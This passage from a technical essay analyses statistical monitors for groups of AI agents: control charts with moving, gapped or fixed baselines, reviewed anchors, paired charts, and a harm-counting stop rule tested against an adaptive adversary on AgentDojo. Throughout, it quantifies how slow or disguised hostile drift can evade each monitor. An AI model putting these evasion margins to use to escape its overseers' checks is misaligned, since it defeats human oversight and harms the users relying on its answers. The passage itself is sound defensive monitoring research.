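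Adding faulty data to a small initial baseline can even improve a chart. With 50 measurements, the limits must lie 3.61 estimated standard deviations from the baseline mean to make the intended false alarm rate likely despite estimation error. With 165, a distance of 3.26 is enough. If the 115 extra measurements all come from a process that has shifted up by 0.25σ, they raise the baseline mean by 0.17σ. The upper limit still typically falls from 3.61σ to about 3.46σ above the original mean, which makes the chart more sensitive. With 500 initial measurements, updating brings little benefit, and Huberts and colleagues advise operators to consider not updating.

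They also propose formulas that choose A and B from the size of the first baseline and the smallest shift that matters. They tried these on 340 measurements of the torque used to tighten bolts in truck engines, where a shift appears shortly after measurement 200. With the original settings, the chart raised its alarm at measurement 255 without ever updating. With the new ones, it updated several times and raised the alarm about 35 measurements earlier. This is a single data set from a process that was stable until the fault, whereas a group of learning agents is not stable even without a fault.

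### Caution against a slow drift

These rules target accidental faults that begin suddenly and then persist. Their effect on a deliberate slow drift depends on what the baseline forgets.

The baseline of Capizzi and Masarotto keeps all the data it has admitted. Suppose the group drifts steadily until it has moved D standard deviations, over a period much longer than the original calibration. If the chart has kept updating, its mean is about D/2 behind the group, and the drift has added D²/12 to its variance. The average term in the sum is then

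(1 + D²/4)/(1 + D²/12)

which reaches 1.5 at D = 2. Once the group has moved about two standard deviations, the updates therefore stop. The chart becomes a fixed chart with an upper limit about 4.5σ above the starting level, and any further drift eventually crosses it.

This rule limits a patient adversary, because moving more slowly does not help. But honest learning also freezes the baseline at the same point, and any further learning then causes false alarms. The rule widens the range within which the group may move, but it cannot follow a group that keeps learning.

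An operator could instead apply the test to a moving baseline, where each update replaces the baseline with the latest 200 measurements. The updates continue indefinitely if the drift is slower than about 0.0024σ per step. Faster drift freezes the baseline and leads to alarms. The plain moving-baseline chart tolerates drift of up to 0.030σ per step, so adding the test lowers the maximum drift speed by a factor of about twelve, for both honest and hostile drift. At half the new maximum speed, the alarm probability is still only about 0.3% per step, and the group moves 5σ in about 4,200 steps. These figures describe average behaviour, and random scatter will sometimes allow an update at a slightly higher speed.

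### A gap between the baseline and the present

A simpler rule leaves a gap of g steps between the newest measurement in the baseline and the present. The gap raises the average age of the baseline data from (w + 1)/2 to g + (w + 1)/2 steps, so the tolerated drift falls to

kσ / (g + (w + 1)/2)

With w = g = 200 and k = 3, this is 0.010σ per step instead of 0.030σ, for legitimate and hostile drift combined.

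A gap is more useful against the chart's other weakness, the growth of its estimated spread. A 200-step gap keeps measurements taken after a jump out of the baseline for the first 200 steps, so the limits stay narrow for that long. A gap also makes fast, steady drift visible. Without one, the lag never exceeds 1.74 estimated standard deviations, however fast the group drifts. With a gap of 200 steps, the lag can reach about 5.2, and any gap longer than 73 steps allows it to exceed 3.

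The gap also gives the operator time to investigate. If someone traces a false answer to its source within 200 steps, the operator can discard the affected measurements before any of them reaches the baseline. However, the gap also makes a legitimate jump cause alarms for 200 steps longer.

The table compares the rules for w = 200 and k = 3, with σ assumed known. The third row uses the test of Capizzi and Masarotto with its original settings.

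| Baseline | Fastest steady drift tolerated, per step | Time a 5σ jump stays outside the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | 0.030σ | 80 steps |
| Moving, with a gap of 200 steps | 0.010σ | 280 steps |
| Moving, with cautious updates | 0.0024σ | Until the operator intervenes |
| Fixed | None | Until the operator intervenes |

Each row down the table is stricter towards honest and hostile change alike.

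### A fixed anchor with reviews

An operator can keep the moving baseline to detect sudden changes and add a fixed anchor to limit total displacement. The anchor is the group's mean coordinate on a date when the operator had good reason to trust the group. The operator compares it with the average of, say, the last 100 measurements, which has a scatter of 0.1σ if the measurements are independent. If the two differ by more than a set limit, a person reviews the group. If the reviewer accepts the change, the current level becomes the new anchor.

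With a limit of 5σ and legitimate drift of 0.01σ per step, a review is due about every 500 steps. If the legitimate drift is instead a random walk with steps of 0.05σ, reviews are due about every 10,000 steps on average. The limit therefore affects both the operator's workload and how much displacement can build up between reviews.

Security then depends on the reviewer's judgement. A reviewer who approves everything turns the anchor into a slow-moving baseline. Even a careful reviewer will find hostile drift hard to notice if most of the change is honest. Suppose hostile drift adds 0.001σ per step to honest drift of 0.01σ. A review is then due every 455 steps, and only 0.45σ of the 5σ under review is hostile. The hostile part reaches 5σ after 11 reviews. If the reviewer has an independent 20% chance of noticing the hostile drift at each review, the drift has a 9% chance of passing all 11.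 If the chance of noticing it is 5%, the drift has a 57% chance of passing. The reviewer would do better with evidence other than the coordinate, such as a sample of answers checked against verified records, and with a comparison to the first anchor as well as the latest.

Distance from the anchor also measures only net displacement. If honest learning moves the coordinate up while hostile drift pushes it down at the same speed, the group stays near the anchor and triggers no review, even though its answers move further and further from where they should be.

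Factories need similar reviews. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024) proposes adding a Phase III to the usual calibration and monitoring phases. In this phase, the operator regularly checks whether the baseline still fits, updates the limits, and considers whether the alarms mattered in practice.

### Running several charts together

Zwetsloot and colleagues support the common advice to run a Shewhart chart, to detect large shifts and single outliers, alongside a CUSUM or EWMA chart, to detect smaller lasting shifts. Helm and colleagues suggest using such a pair to monitor agents, with a moving baseline for both charts, because a schedule of defection that evades one chart may not evade the other. They say only that the pair may narrow the set of successful schedules, and a slow enough drift still evades both charts.

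Charts with different baselines complement each other better than charts that share one. A sudden jump triggers a moving-baseline chart and, if it is large enough, also an anchor chart, whose baseline is fixed. A slow drift triggers only the anchor chart. The operator can therefore infer from the pattern of alarms how fast the change was, but not who caused it.

Every added chart adds false alarms. Two charts with a false alarm rate of 0.27% each have a combined rate of up to 0.54%, or one false alarm in 185 steps instead of 370. The actual rate is lower if the charts tend to raise false alarms at the same time, which is likely when they use the same measurements. To guarantee a combined rate of at most 0.27%, the operator can halve each chart's rate by widening its limits from 3 to 3.2 standard deviations. A Shewhart chart then takes an average of 73 steps instead of 44 to detect a lasting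 shift of one standard deviation. Three charts would need limits of 3.3 standard deviations.

This calculation applies to a healthy group that isn't learning. If the group learns, a fixed chart in the combination raises false alarms whatever the other charts do. Requiring both charts to agree before raising an alarm would avoid these, but would miss a slow attack because the moving-baseline chart doesn't detect it. It seems better to respond differently to each chart. An alarm on the moving-baseline chart could lead to an immediate investigation, and one on the fixed chart to a scheduled review.

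### Limiting harm instead of detecting drift

All these rules treat movement of the group's coordinate as the problem. An operator who can recognise harmful events when they happen could count those instead and let the answers drift. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) analyses a monitor that counts harmful events and can permanently stop the system.

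The operator sets a reference rate p₀, which is the highest probability of a harmful event per task that counts as normal, and the number of tasks H for which the system may run. The monitor compares p₀ with H alternative rates r, spaced evenly between p₀ and 1. If K of the first t tasks had a harmful event, the likelihood ratio for one alternative is

(r/p₀)^K × [(1 − r)/(1 − p₀)]^(t − K)

The monitor averages this over all the alternatives and permanently stops the system when the average reaches 1/α. For example, suppose p₀ and α are both 0.05 and H is 24. The threshold 1/α is then 20. A harmful event in the first task raises the average from 1 to 10.5. Another in the second task raises it to about 138, so the monitor stops the system.

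Singh proves two guarantees. If the probability of a harmful event never exceeds p₀ in a system that is not under attack, the monitor stops that system within H tasks with a probability of at most α. And for H of at least 8, the number of harmful events never exceeds p₀ times the number of tasks performed by more than

√[½H(ln(H/α) + (1 − p₀)/(4p₀))] + 1

The second guarantee holds for every possible sequence of events, even if the adversary sees the monitor's calculations, because a high observed rate makes the likelihood ratio for a nearby alternative grow exponentially. If the observed rate exceeds p₀ by x, that ratio is at least roughly e^(2tx²). Until the monitor stops the system, every ratio is below H/α, so the excess tx stays below about √[½t·ln(H/α)].

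The table gives the bound for p₀ = 0.225 and α = 0.05.

| Tasks | Events expected at the reference rate | Largest excess | Largest excess per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.5 | 21.6 | 0.216 |
| 1,000 | 225 | 74 | 0.074 |
| 10,000 | 2,250 | 257 | 0.026 |

With a hundred times as many tasks, the bound grows only about twelvefold. Singh also calculated that, for 100 tasks, the highest average excess an adversary could achieve is 13.7 if at most 88% of tasks could end in a harmful event, which is well below the bound.

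The reference rate p₀ must stay fixed. If the operator re-estimated it from recent events, the monitor would absorb a gradual rise in harm, just as a moving baseline absorbs a drift. It is also important to test for many alternative rates. A monitor that tests only for a rate of 0.88 accumulates no evidence on average when the actual rate is steady at up to about 0.58, so the excess can grow in proportion to the number of tasks. In the same 100-task calculation, this monitor's worst average excess was 35.2.

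### The live test

Singh tested the monitor on agents that carried out simulated banking tasks in AgentDojo, a security benchmark. An adversarial controller had access to the monitor's exact rule and, before each task, its current value. Each condition had 48 runs of up to 24 tasks, and both p₀ and α were 0.05. The table gives averages per run. The single-alternative monitor tested only for a rate of 0.5.

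| Monitor | Violations | Tasks executed | Violations per executed task | Runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.00 | 24.00 | 0.50 | 0 of 48 |
| Mixture | 3.81 | 12.21 | 0.31 | 45 of 48 |
| Single alternative | 4.71 | 16.69 | 0.28 | 38 of 48 |

The mixture monitor cut violations by 68%, but it also cut the work done by about half. At the unmonitored rate, the 12.21 tasks it executed would have produced 6.1 violations. Stopping early therefore accounts for about 5.9 of the 8.2 violations avoided, and a lower violation rate before the stop accounts for the other 2.3. The mixture monitor's advantage over the single-alternative one came entirely from stopping sooner, since its violation rate per executed task was slightly higher.

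The test does not show that the theoretical bound is useful over only 24 tasks. For p₀ = 0.05, the bound permits up to 13.7 violations in total, more than the average without any monitor. Applied to recordings of shorter runs with four tasks each, the monitor would have reduced violations only from 2.00 to 1.56 per run.

The monitor raised no false alarms in 48 control runs without an attack. But those runs had no violations, so they could not show how often the monitor stops a healthy system whose violation rate is close to the reference. Singh has not released the code or the records of individual tasks, which makes the results hard to check.

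### Conditions for the guarantee

The monitor needs prompt outcome records that the adversary cannot alter. If a harmful event is discovered only 500 tasks later, the system may perform up to another 500 tasks before the monitor reacts. In a group of agents, a harmful event could be a false answer to a user. Someone would have to check the answers against verified records, and if the operator checks only one in ten, the guarantee covers only the harm in the checked answers.

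Legitimate change must not raise the rate of harmful events above p₀. Agents may learn at any speed without affecting the monitor if their failure rate stays low. But if harder tasks raise the honest rate from 0.225 to 0.30, a monitor with H = 10,000 would typically stop the healthy system after about 400 tasks. An operator can avoid this by setting p₀ higher, but an adversary can then exploit the gap between the honest rate and p₀. If the honest rate is 0.15 and p₀ is 0.225, an attack can add 750 events in 10,000 tasks without exceeding p₀, in addition to the excess of up to 257.

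For rare events, Singh's formula is far too pessimistic. With p₀ = 0.001, H = 10,000 and α = 0.05, about ten events are expected, and the formula allows for up to about 1,145 more. Most of that excess comes from a crude approximation in the proof. A direct calculation from the condition that no likelihood ratio has reached H/α shows that the monitor would stop the system by the 30th event, an excess of about 20. The method is more promising for rare harm than the published bound suggests, but it is still unsuitable where a single event would be a disaster, because the monitor reacts only after events occur.

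The stop must also be permanent. If an operator divides 10,000 tasks into ten periods and starts a new monitor in each, the bound for p₀ = 0.225 rises from 257 excess events to 744. The probability of at least one false alarm can rise from 5% to about 40% if the periods are independent. In a group with shared memories, honest agents may also still hold the false answers that caused the harm when the system restarts. Yu and colleagues found that such beliefs barely faded after their sources stopped communicating, so the operator would have to correct or restore the agents' memories before letting them work again.
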